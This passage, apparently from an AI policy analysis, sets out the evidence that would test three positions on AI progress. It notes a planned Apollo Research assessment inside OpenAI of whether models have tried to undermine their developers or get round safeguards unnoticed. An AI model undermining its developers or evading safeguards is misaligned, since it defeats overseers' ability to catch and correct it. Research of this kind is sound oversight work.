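| Bottlenecks will set the pace | American output per hour grows by more than 5% a year for several years, well beyond the technology industry and without major reforms |
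| Development should slow or stop | Outside assessors with full access find, over several generations of models, that safeguards hold even when the models try to get round them |
| Barriers to use should fall | Places that relax their rules see more serious accidents, or adopt the technology no faster than places that don't |

The first two tests will take years. Evidence on safeguards should come sooner, because Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, plans to have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers and whether anyone would notice. If the work began soon after the agreement, it should finish around March 2027.
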